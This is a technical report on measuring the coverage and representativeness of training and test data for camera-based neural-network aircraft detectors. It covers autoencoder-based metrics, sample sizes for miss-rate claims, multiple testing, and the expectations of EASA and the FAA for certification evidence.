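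The comparison with neuron-based metrics is more informative. Dola and colleagues added batches of artificially altered images to a test set and checked whether each metric rose by at least 1%. Their own metric did so in 20 of 25 cases, and strong neuron activation coverage did so in 6. Distance-based surprise coverage, which measures how far the neurons' outputs on a test image are from their outputs on the training images, came closest with 17. Its overall sensitivity didn't differ significantly from that of their metric.

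### Dependence on the encoder

A coverage figure based on learned features cannot be interpreted without knowing which encoder produced them. Dola and colleagues trained several autoencoders on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found between 11 and 63 useful dimensions. Dividing each dimension into 20 sections gives 1.3 million possible triples for one encoder and 318 million for another, before removing impossible ones. The filter also matters, since three filters accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845 of 2,000 altered images. An applicant could choose the combination that gives the highest percentage, so a fair rule would fix the encoder, filter and sections before anyone calculates coverage.

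A more serious problem is that Dola and colleagues train the encoder on the same images as the network under test. If those images contain no water, the filter may reject a test image of a helicopter over the sea as unfamiliar, and the image then doesn't count towards coverage. Otherwise the encoder places it among the land images, where it may fill a cell that has nothing to do with water. Either way, the metric doesn't show that water is missing. The method can therefore check whether the test images are as varied as the training images, but not whether the training images cover the ODD.

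Training the encoder on a much wider set of unlabelled flight recordings would help, as would inspecting the rejected images instead of discarding them. But the recordings would have to include water, so the developer still needs an independent list of conditions to decide where to fly.

An autoencoder can miss small targets, a problem that doesn't arise with digits and sprites. It learns to reproduce the whole image as accurately as possible, but a light aircraft at 4 km covers only about 20 of the 262,144 pixels in a tile, less than 0.01%, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. For their largest experiment, Dola and colleagues shrank photographs to 32 by 32 pixels to save time. Shrinking a tile that much would reduce the aircraft to less than one pixel, and the feature space would then describe the clouds and fields but not the traffic. Encoding a small crop around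 each labelled aircraft would be better, though a crop leaves out the wider scene.

### Turning an empty cell into a flight

A flight-test team can work out what to record from a missing pair such as "rotorcraft against water", but not from "dimension 4 in section 17 and dimension 9 in section 2". Dola and colleagues argue that the learned features need no human meaning for the metric to work, which is true for comparing two datasets but not for planning a flight.

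The decoder, the second half of an autoencoder, can generate an image for any point in the feature space. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses this to generate test images for chosen combinations, including rare ones. A developer could look at several such images, recognise a condition such as a low sun over snow, and request a flight in that condition. This works only if the images show something recognisable and the cell corresponds to one condition. "Rare" here means far from the centre of the feature space, which isn't the same as rare in operation.

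Using the generated images directly as tests is riskier. Byun and Rayadurgam generated digits until a network had got 1,000 of them wrong, but a person accepted only 663 of those as valid errors. The rest were mislabelled or too confusing for a human. A distant aircraft is harder to judge than a digit, and a generated image has no real scene behind it to check. It would usually be safer to find the real images closest to the empty cell and identify what they have in common.

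The feature space has another use, in which meaning matters less. Byun and Rayadurgam also built a monitor for a prototype system that taxis an aircraft, one of the few uses of these features on aviation images. For κ latent dimensions, it calculates

confidence = exp(−(z₁² + … + z_κ²) / 2κ)

where the z values are the image's position in the feature space. The examples they show include the end of the runway, its edge and an area with skid marks, and the confidence roughly matched how common each situation was in the training data. The formula gives the highest score, 1, to an image at the exact centre. A typical image should score about 0.61, and Dola and colleagues' shell would exclude the centre altogether because almost no images belong there. A bland or featureless image could therefore get a higher score than an ordinary one.

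### Features from large vision models

A developer can also use features from a large vision model that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images. This avoids building the feature space from the same data it is supposed to check. Such models commonly represent an image as hundreds of numbers, which is too many dimensions for a grid. Dividing each of 768 dimensions into two sections, for example, would give about 10²³¹ cells. The practical options are to group similar images into clusters and count the filled ones, or to measure the distance from each in-service image to its nearest neighbour in the training set.

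Little published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use these features to measure the coverage of runway or airborne-traffic datasets, so how well they would work is mostly unknown. General image collections probably contain few aircraft 8 pixels wide, and a model trained to recognise the main subject of a photograph may treat a distant aircraft as noise. A developer could test the features with little effort by removing every image with a water background from a training set and checking whether the metric flags water images from service as unfamiliar. Repeating the test with only the aircraft changed, for example from fixed-wing to rotorcraft against identical skies, would show whether the features respond to the aircraft at all.

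Requirements could also refer to distances between datasets. *Quantifying Dataset Properties for Systematic Artificial Neural Network Classifier Verification* (White, Hond and Asgari, 2020) proposes a measure of how much the test data differ from the training data, and suggests that a requirement specify how a network's performance is allowed to vary with that difference. For example, a traffic detector's miss rate might have to stay below 3% for test sets similar to the training data and below 5% for sets up to a stated distance away, so a high score on test images that closely resemble the training images would not be enough.

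## How many images a cell needs and what a filled cell shows

One image is enough to fill a cell, a pair of conditions or a combination of learned features. Stefani and colleagues want data in every cell that remains after they apply their constraints, but they accept a single data point in each. A developer can calculate these coverage figures without running the detector, so they would be the same for a detector that never reported an aircraft as for a perfect one.

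### Three conditions for revealing a fault

Testers of ordinary software have the same problem, because a faulty line of code doesn't always produce a wrong answer. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, list three things that have to happen, in order, before a fault causes a failure:

1. An input makes the program execute the fault.
2. The fault produces a wrong value in the program's data.
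3. The wrong value affects the output.

For example, suppose a program should double a number and report whether the result exceeds 100, but the code squares the number instead. An input of 2 gives 4 either way. An input of 5 gives 25 instead of 10, but the program still correctly answers "no". An input of 20 gives 400 instead of 40, so the program wrongly answers "yes". All three inputs execute the faulty line and give it full code coverage, but only the last produces a wrong answer.

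Stefani and colleagues point out that filling a cell meets only the first condition. Suppose a detector reports an aircraft when its confidence exceeds 0.5, but it responds too weakly to rotorcraft against hazy water. It might give a test image of a large white helicopter a confidence of 0.55, where a sound detector would give 0.9. The image fills the cell and the output is correct, but a slightly darker helicopter might get 0.45 and go unreported.

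Voas and Miller's experiments suggested that faults are harder to detect in code that has many more possible inputs than outputs. A traffic detector is an extreme case, since it reduces 786,432 colour values to a few boxes. Voas and Miller's remedy is to make such code return more of its internal state. For a detector, this could mean recording the confidence for every labelled aircraft instead of just a hit or a miss, so that the 0.55 would stand out.

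A wrong output is useful only if somebody notices it. Li and Offutt added this as a fourth condition, according to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019). For images, noticing a wrong output depends on the labels. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a network can learn to repeat systematic labelling errors, and that evaluation against the same labels won't expose them. If annotators overlook the same faint aircraft as the detector, the cell passes despite the missed aircraft.

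### Images needed for a miss-rate claim

A more useful question than whether a cell contains an image is how high the detector's miss rate there could be. If the detector misses a share p of the aircraft in a cell, the chance that it finds the aircraft in all of n independent test images is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the developer needs enough images to make that chance at most 5%:

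n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. The same rule gave the upper limit of 3/n for a condition absent from n flights. For a miss rate of 1%, the exact answer is 299 images.

A single correct detection gives an upper limit of 95% on the miss rate. A developer could therefore fill every cell with one image, find no detector errors, and still not have ruled out a miss rate of 90% in any particular cell.

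A cell needs more images if the target is stricter or if the detector misses some of the aircraft. The table gives the number per cell for 95% confidence and the total for the toy envelope's 288 cells.

| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | 288 cells, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 8,352 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 16,992 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 86,112 |
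| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 | 862,560 |

The plan in the no-miss column needs the fewest images, but a good detector would probably fail it. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of processing 299 images without a miss. To have a 95% chance of passing all 288 cells, it would have to miss fewer than one aircraft in 1.7 million. A realistic plan has to allow some misses. With about 2,550 images per cell and up to 17 misses allowed, the 0.5% detector would pass each cell about 90% of the time, but the 288 cells would need about 730,000 images in total.

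The developer also has to choose the plan before seeing the results. Suppose the plan is 299 images without a miss, and after one miss the developer collects another 174 images to reach the 473 in the next column. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% then has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Retraining the detector on the missed image is worse, because the old test images have then influenced the detector and the developer needs new ones.

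These numbers are for test images. No comparable formula gives the number of training images a cell needs. A developer can train the network on more and more images from the cell until the miss rate stops falling, but measuring the miss rate also requires test images.

### From frames to independent images

The 299 images have to be independent, and the 540 frames from one recorded approach aren't. To measure how long errors last, Balduzzi and colleagues used the integrated autocorrelation time:

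τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between errors one frame apart, ρ₂ the correlation two frames apart, and so on. If errors are uncorrelated, τ is 1. N frames give an average about as precise as N/τ independent images would, so N/τ is called the effective sample size. The table converts the published times, which are averages over the real approaches in the training set.

| Quantity estimated from the image | Autocorrelation time | In frames | Effective images per approach |
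|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 3.09 s | 18.5 | 29 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 3.52 s | 21.1 | 26 |
| Inclination angle | 3.36 s | 20.2 | 27 |
| Left-right angle | 3.00 s | 18.0 | 30 |
| Bisector angle | 2.72 s | 16.3 | 33 |

A faster camera would hardly help. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images at 30 frames per second would take 9 hours of flight instead of 46. But if errors still lasted three seconds, those images would be equivalent to only about 11,000 independent ones instead of 55,000.

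A single cell gets only part of each approach. If the grid has ten distance intervals and the aircraft spends 9 seconds in each, one approach adds 54 frames to a cell, equivalent to about three independent images. Collecting 299 independent images would take roughly 90 to 120 approaches for each combination of the other parameters. Balduzzi and colleagues recorded just over 40 approaches in three two-hour flights in Florida, so 120 approaches would take about 18 hours of flying.

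Even these figures are probably too generous, for two reasons. First, the formula for the correlations subtracts each approach's own average error. If the network places a runway 10 pixels too low throughout an approach, the calculation doesn't count that shared error as correlation. When a share r of the variation in errors comes from differences between approaches, m otherwise independent images from one approach are worth only

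m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, the 26 images in the table's second row count as about 7 independent images, and one approach can never count as more than 10, however many frames it contains.

Second, the published times describe errors in position and angle, not missed aircraft. A developer would have to measure how long misses last, which is impossible in a cell with no misses. A cautious alternative for the traffic detector is to count each encounter once per cell. An encounter that passes through all four distance intervals of the toy envelope would then count in four cells, so the 86,112 images would require at least 21,528 encounters.

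### Weak regions behind a good average

Few developers could collect that many encounters. Cima and colleagues warn that reporting one miss rate for the whole test set instead can hide weak regions, as it did for the detector that missed every aircraft against water.

An average can hide how much errors differ between groups of runways. Balduzzi and colleagues measured the errors below after 275 passes through the training data. Each is an error in the distance in the image from a runway's vanishing point to its near end.

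| Validation images | Median error | 95th percentile | Errors within the network's stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buochs | 1.1 pixels | 31.9 pixels | 80% |
| Florida, one runway | 1.8 pixels | 12.9 pixels | 63% |
| Brno | 5.8 pixels | 51.6 pixels | 28% |
| Runways excluded from training | 17.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels | 27% |

The choice of statistic affects the comparison, as does the grouping. Buochs has a smaller median error than the Florida runway but a much larger 95th percentile error, so which one looks better depends on the statistic used. Averages of signed errors can be even more misleading. If a network places the runway 10 pixels too high at half the airports and 10 pixels too low at the others, its average error is zero even though it is wrong at every airport.

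Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that could produce the same average. Changing a single pixel might be enough to correct an isolated error, and the next frame is no more likely than usual to be wrong. Other errors persist through a whole region, like the streaks of misses described earlier. Averaging over subsets is a way to find these persistent errors. Cima and colleagues would then correct the training data or, if that isn't possible, identify the region and deal with it by other means. They don't say how many subsets to examine or how large each should be.

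### Testing hundreds of cells

When a developer tests many cells, some will look bad by chance. Suppose a detector misses 1% of aircraft in every cell, and each of the 288 cells has 299 independent test images. Cells would average about three misses, but about 3% of them would have seven or more, enough to fail an ordinary test at the 5% level. About nine cells would therefore fail even though the detector is equally accurate in every cell.

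The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, here 288. A cell then fails only if a normal cell would have less than a 0.017% chance of doing as badly, which takes at least 12 misses. This makes false alarms rare, but it also detects fewer of the cells with high miss rates. A cell with a miss rate of 3% would fail about 80% of the time if seven misses were enough to fail it, but only about 20% of the time if it took 12.

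The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a compromise. It ranks the cells from lowest p-value to highest, finds the last rank i at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × i/288, and flags every cell up to that rank. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the flagged cells are false alarms.

If new data are available, testing twice is better still. The developer can flag every cell with seven or more misses, collect another 299 images for each, and apply the same limit again. On average, only 0.3 of the roughly nine false alarms would fail the second test, while a cell with a 3% miss rate would fail both tests nearly two-thirds of the time. The second test needs about 2,700 more images for the false alarms, plus 299 for each cell that really is weak.

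Claiming that the detector is good enough risks the opposite mistake, passing a bad cell. Whether a correction is needed here depends on what the developer does with the failures. If the developer accepts the detector only when all 288 cells pass, 299 images per cell are enough without a correction. A detector with a cell above 1% then has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, because that cell would have to pass.

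But if the developer removes the failing cells from the envelope and keeps the rest, some of the remaining cells may have passed by luck. With a true miss rate of 1.1% everywhere, ten or eleven cells would pass a test of 299 images without a miss, and the narrowed envelope would contain only those cells. To be 95% confident in all the remaining cells, the developer has to divide the 5% by 288 here as well, which raises the requirement from 299 images per cell to 862. Balduzzi and colleagues use the same method on a smaller scale. They divide a failure probability of one in ten million among 12 statements about the averages and spreads of six errors, so that all 12 hold at once. The method works even if the results are correlated, as they would be when one flight contributes images to several cells.

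The upper limits for individual cells are a poor basis for estimating the overall risk. If all 288 cells were equally common in service and had 299 images each without a miss, averaging their limits would give an overall limit of 1%. Treating the 86,112 images as one sample would give a limit of about 0.0035%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. A developer should therefore use the cell limits to look for weak regions, but calculate the overall rate from all the data.

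### Pooling neighbouring cells

A developer with too few images per cell can combine neighbouring cells. If three adjacent distance intervals have 100 images each and no misses, together they support a claim that the miss rate is below about 1%, whereas each alone supports only a limit of 3%. But the 1% applies to the average of the three, so one interval could still have a miss rate of 3% if the other two had a rate of zero.

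To say more about each interval, the developer has to assume that the miss rate changes smoothly. If neighbouring intervals differ by at most half a percentage point, the worst case is 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%, so no interval exceeds 1.5%. The smoothness assumption is plausible for distance while the aircraft gradually gets smaller, but less so where it shrinks to a pixel or two and may disappear between one interval and the next. It can fail for sun position, because glare can begin abruptly when the sun enters the picture. Background and aircraft type have no order, so there is no reason to expect a detector that works against terrain to work against water.

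Isolated errors have little effect on pooling because they are scattered over all the cells. A persistent weakness that affects only some of the pooled cells does more harm, because good results from the other cells dilute it. To check parameter ranges that a developer has merged, Stefani and colleagues suggest temporarily dividing them more finely to see whether any new safety-critical behaviour appears. When there are few misses to compare, a difference would probably show up in the detector's confidence sooner than in its miss rate.

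Bayesian statistics can make the borrowing explicit. The developer starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is known about the miss rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If neighbouring cells justify a prior worth 200 images without a miss, about 100 new images are enough for the 1% claim. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using such information when a test has produced no failures, partly because priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. For the same claim, two common ones would require 298 images and about 190. However, a prior based on images over land would make a detector look safer over water even if it wasn't, so the developer has to justify treating the cells as similar before counting the borrowed images.

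In the landing system, position errors can differ between cells even when the network's errors don't. Balduzzi and colleagues simulated a straight and a curved approach, drawing the network's errors from the same distribution for both. Before filtering, the errors in lateral deviation and altitude were fairly low on the straight approach and very high on the curved one, because converting image measurements to aircraft position magnifies errors more in some positions than in others. Pooling the two approaches would be reasonable for a claim about the network but not for one about the guidance. The system's filter removed much of the noise, but the simulation assumed that errors in successive frames were independent, whereas the measured errors lasted about three seconds.

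## What aviation regulators ask for as evidence of coverage

The size of the cells, the number of images in each and the rules for pooling them eventually have to satisfy a certification authority. EASA has described its expectations in the most detail, in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, which defines completeness and representativeness. This issue, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work together with one (Level 2). EASA states that the paper isn't definitive guidance, but the agency can apply it to a particular project through a document called a Certification Review Item.

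### What the objectives specify

The Concept Paper separates objectives, which an applicant should meet, from "anticipated means of compliance", which are suggested ways to meet them. For the data, the applicant should write quality requirements, including requirements for completeness and representativeness (DA-04), verify the data against them (DM-07), and do a final check that the ODD and the datasets were appropriate (DM-08). The applicant should also confirm that verification is complete for the trained model (LM-16) and for the finished component (IMP-12).

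Most of the wording on coverage is in the means of compliance:

| Objective | Suggested evidence | Metric | Threshold | Cell size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-07, completeness | Divide the input space into hypercubes (cells) and count the points in each | Points per hypercube, as an example | None | "The granularity required" for each parameter |
| DM-07, representativeness | Compare distributions with a Z-test, chi-square test or Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Test statistics, as examples | None | Not applicable |
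| DM-08 | "Coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" | None | "The necessary level" | None |
| LM-16 and IMP-12 | Evaluate performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" | Pairs | All | None |

The only threshold is the word "all" in the last row, and the applicant has to supply the other thresholds. EASA expects stricter data quality requirements for more critical components but doesn't say how much stricter. One objective, LM-12, mentions the whole ODD in its own text, but it concerns stability, meaning whether small disturbances such as sensor noise change the model's output, and it doesn't define a coverage metric either.

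EASA explains that applicants must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and, usually, "extensive expert work and expert judgement". That is a good reason not to prescribe one cell size, since no single rule would suit both distance and weather. But without a prescribed size, two applicants can report 100% coverage of the same envelope on very different grids.

EASA also wants developers of safety-related applications to choose test data independently of the training and validation data, but it explains independence only as having no data point in common. A random split by video frame would meet that definition, even though such a split made the landing system's typical error look about 11 times smaller than it was on new runways. An applicant should therefore separate the datasets by flight, and by runway or region if the system has to work in new places.

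### Two readings of full coverage

The toy envelope has ten pairs of parameters, such as distance and background, but 101 pairs of values, such as "1–2 km, against water". "All pairs of ODD parameters" literally means the ten. A developer could draw ten plots, as the landing system's team did for most of its parameters, and argue that the evaluation had covered every pair even if some plots had large gaps. Stefani and colleagues interpret LM-16 as pairwise combinatorial coverage, which requires covering all 101 pairs of values. This reading is more useful because each missing pair is a condition that someone can record.

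An image of each pair still isn't enough, because LM-16 concerns the model's performance. If each pair needed 299 independent test images, as in the earlier 1% miss-rate claim, a well-balanced set of 4,784 images (16 × 299) would be enough, while 299 images for each of the 288 cells would total 86,112.

The meaning of "the whole ODD" is equally uncertain. In one paper, the DLR team treats pairwise coverage as the counterpart to representativeness in EASA's scheme. In another, Stefani and colleagues describe EASA's criterion as exhaustive and require data in every cell that remains after applying constraints. The smaller VerticalCAS grid that the DLR team used has 11,120 pairs of intervals but 192,000 cells. The Concept Paper doesn't clearly support the stricter reading, because it gives hypercubes only as an example and DM-08 requires only "the necessary level" of completeness. An applicant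 would do well to agree on a reading with the authority before collecting data, because the amount of flying depends on it.

### The MLEAP project

EASA expected a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to provide more methods, along with criteria for when to use them. The final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), appeared in May of that year, two months after the Concept Paper. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. It worked on three aviation tasks:

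- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target word error rate of 10%;
- finding dents and lightning damage in images of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%;
- replacing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, with a neural network.

None of these uses a camera in flight. Damage inspection is the closest to traffic detection because its data are images, but an inspector can move closer to a suspicious mark or photograph it again.

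The consortium identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness and drew on over 80 references to choose methods. It tried them on small datasets, then on larger ones for similar tasks, and finally on the aviation data. The Concept Paper describes four methods from the project's interim report:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Projects the data onto the two or three directions in which they vary most, so that a person can look for clusters and empty areas |
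| Graph-based analysis | Follows combinations of feature values through a tree to show how unevenly the data are spread over them |
| Entropy-based analysis | Looks for regions so complex that the dataset probably has too few examples of them |
| Sample-wise similarity analysis | Compares two datasets, such as training and test data |

EASA's advice on principal component analysis conflicts with its definition of representativeness. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly and suggests thinning out dense clusters. But runway approaches cluster around ordinary glide slopes, so a representative dataset should have the same cluster. An applicant who thinned out that cluster could improve the plot and then fail the chi-square test. The plot is still useful for finding empty areas, but not every cluster is a fault. Similarity analysis, like set difference coverage, can't reveal a gap common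 to both datasets.

The MLEAP Consortium's final report describes the results as encouraging. The methods gave information about tables and images, but not about speech embeddings, which represent recordings as lists of numbers. The consortium dismissed few methods outright, but most of the methods weren't designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and none could isolate the effect of even a few of the 15 factors. The consortium concludes that "all methods thus remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need rigorous expert analysis.

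Its main recommendation is to combine methods and use both the ODD and the trained model. The ODD first determines what data to collect, and the model's behaviour then reveals biases in the data that the developer should correct. The developer should look for these biases in the validation results, because EASA warns that changing the data or training after seeing the test results may invalidate the test set, and the applicant may then need a new one.

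The MLEAP consortium calls its selection of methods neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. An applicant can therefore cite MLEAP to justify choosing a method, but would have more difficulty citing it as proof that a given result is good enough.

### The ForMuLA study

ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a 2023 study by EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, proposed a more direct check. The developer divides the ODD into subspaces at the required granularity and verifies that each contains enough examples. The study suggests choosing the examples through planned experiments and Latin hypercube sampling. Stefani and colleagues describe this check as the closest regulatory counterpart to their own method.

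Latin hypercube sampling divides each parameter into n intervals and picks n points so that every interval of every parameter contains exactly one. With ten intervals for each of the landing system's six position and orientation parameters, ten images would fill all 60 intervals but contain at most 150 of the 1,500 pairs of intervals from different parameters, and fill ten of the million cells. The method spreads a few examples well, but it doesn't ensure that combinations of intervals are present.

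Stefani and colleagues make three criticisms of ForMuLA:

- It doesn't specify how fine the subspaces should be.
- Its case study has only two categorical parameters, mission pattern and operating environment, and the team judged the distribution by eye instead of calculating a metric.
- Sampling provides coverage only on average, with no guarantee for each subspace.

The criticism of the visual check matters most for larger envelopes. With two parameters of a few categories each, a reader can see every count, so a formula would add little. Nobody could inspect the toy envelope's 288 cells as reliably. The objection to sampling is easier to answer. If all 288 cells were equally likely, 1,000 random draws would leave about nine empty on average, but the developer could then count the samples in each cell and fill the empty ones.

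Granularity is also a problem for the DLR team, which set the VerticalCAS intervals by expert judgement. It made the altitude intervals slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320 and assumed, for the demonstration, that every part of a parameter's range was equally critical. ForMuLA is stricter in one respect, because it calls for a sufficient number of examples per subspace, while the DLR criterion needs only one.

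### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA is turning parts of its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

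The specifications respond to the European Union's AI Act. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete for the intended purpose. This wording is as unspecific as the Concept Paper's. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory team at CAE, a flight-training company, describes EASA's proposal as high-level requirements that don't depend on the technology. Such requirements are unlikely to set a cell size for camera images.

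In June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may not be present during the operation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested questions for applicants, including how they selected and labelled the data, whether the data are representative, and whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The paper gives no figure for sufficient coverage.

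More detail may come from an industry standard that SAE International is developing as ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, as ED-324. The Concept Paper says that the choice of ODD parameters should follow from industry standards, and that EASA will refine its data quality guidance as the committee writing this standard makes progress. A draft went out for comment on 1 August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the annual report that EUROCAE (2026) issued that June still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's work programme planned a separate document of supporting information for June 2027, so applicants may have the standard for some time before that document is available.

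The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appears to have published no comparable list of data objectives. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles, such as introducing AI step by step and using industry standards. It also distinguishes systems that have finished learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. The FAA has worked with NASA and industry on a more general approach called Overarching Properties, in which an applicant argues that a product has three properties instead of completing a prescribed list of activities:

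- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Coverage figures would mainly support correctness, because the cells list the foreseeable conditions and the counts show which ones the developer tested. They would provide less support for innocuity, because a detector could pass its tests in every cell and still mistake a traffic cone for a helicopter. As with EASA's objectives, the applicant would have to propose the metric and justify the threshold.

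Neither Daedalean nor any regulator appears to have announced certification of the company's traffic detector, or of a similar camera-based detector that uses a neural network. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists visual traffic detection among concrete uses of AI in aviation but doesn't indicate which of them have approval. Applicants therefore have no public example of coverage evidence that an authority has accepted for such a detector.

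### What a coverage submission would contain

The objectives imply most of what a submission would contain, though EASA sets no format for one. The table shows what each part might contain for the toy envelope and what it would be based on.

| Part | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter list | Five parameters, with ranges, definitions and the way each image gets its label | Expert judgement |
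| Cell sizes, with reasons | Distance cut at 500 m, 1 km and 2 km because apparent size halves with each doubling | Geometry, plus a judgement about how much variation a cell may contain |
| Excluded combinations | Drones at 2–4 km, which are less than one pixel wide | Geometry, plus a decision to promise nothing there |
| Expected proportions | Share of encounters against each background | Flight records and maps, with judgement where records are biased |
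| Counts | Independent encounters per cell and pair, listed separately for each dataset | Counting, after deciding which images are independent |
| Performance | Misses per cell or pair, with confidence limits | Calculation, after choosing an acceptable miss rate |
| Gaps | Each empty cell, how the developer filled it, or why it remains empty | Judgement, especially about simulated images |

Suppose the developer has images of everything in the toy envelope except rotorcraft against water. Excluding drones at 2–4 km leaves 264 cells, of which 240 contain data, so the coverage ratio is 91%. Six helicopter encounters over water, one for each combination of sun position and visibility, could fill the 24 empty cells if the helicopter passes through all four distances each time.

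Suppose the flight-test team completes five of the six but never finds a hazy day with the sun ahead, so it fills the last four cells with simulated images. Coverage is 100% with simulation and 98.5% (260 of 264) without it. The submission should report both figures, because EASA ideally wants real-world test data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. Its example of appropriate use is data at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope, where recording can be dangerous. Haze over water is inconvenient to find but not dangerous to record, so an authority could reasonably ask the team to keep looking.

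The developer also has to explain why distant drones are excluded. A landing system can withhold guidance on a steep approach, but a traffic detector can't switch itself off when a drone is 3 km away, because it hasn't detected the drone. Excluding drones at that distance limits what the developer claims, but the aircraft can still encounter them. The safety assessment then has to show that detecting a drone at 2 km leaves enough time to avoid it.

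### The steps that rest on judgement

Most of the judgement is needed before any images are counted. For the parameter list, EASA asks the applicant to validate the requirements (DA-07) and suggests that subject matter experts review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. Such a review can find omissions but can't prove that the list is complete. Experts also differ in how much detail they include. When Werner and colleagues applied their framework to a collision-avoidance system, the resulting ODD was more detailed than other ODDs for the same use.

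EASA also lets the developer restrict the ODD to the part of the operational domain where the model performs well enough, and stop refining the ODD once the model meets its performance requirements. Restricting the ODD is sensible if the rest of the system handles the excluded conditions. But a developer could use this to remove every cell where the model performs poorly, so the submission should include earlier versions of the ODD and the reason for each change. For a weather restriction, for example, it should state what detects other aircraft when the haze is too thick for the network.

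For representativeness, EASA advises applicants to set requirements for choosing and checking a technique before they pick one, so that they don't justify the choice after the fact. It makes sense to set cell boundaries, exclusions and sample sizes in advance for the same reason. If a developer changes them after seeing the counts, the submission can report the result on both the old grid and the new one.

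A reviewer can check other parts directly, with little judgement. EASA wants every operation on the data to be reproducible and treats the datasets as configuration items, so the developer has to record each version and control changes to it. With the dataset, the labels and the script, an authority could recalculate every count, or try different cell boundaries to see whether the conclusion changes. Tools that derive an ODD from data can also help. Christensen and colleagues suggest that their method could supply evidence for DA-04, DA-07 and DM-07, but add that it doesn't establish every aspect of data quality.

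### When the system or its use changes

A submission describes one model in one envelope. The Concept Paper lists which objectives apply again after each of four kinds of change. DM-08 applies again after all four, even a move to different computer hardware, for which EASA expects no new data.

If a system approved for one airport moves to another, the applicant has to collect and verify data for the new conditions. EASA expects the ranges of the ODD parameters to change but generally expects no new parameters. That may be too optimistic for camera-based systems. A network trained on images of Lisbon lost most of its accuracy at an airport in Qatar, and an ODD written for Lisbon might well have had no parameter for the colour of the ground.

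Reusing an aircraft detector to find drones counts as a change of application, and nearly all the objectives apply again. In the toy envelope, adding drones as a third class alongside fixed-wing aircraft and rotorcraft raises the number of cells from 192 to 288. A dataset that filled every cell before the change would cover 67% of the cells after it.

If a developer buys a trained model, EASA asks for a test dataset but not for the usual division into training, validation and test data, and lets the developer rely on the supplier's documentation for several of the learning objectives. The developer can still measure how well the test data cover the ODD, but perhaps only the supplier knows whether the training data included, for example, a helicopter against water.
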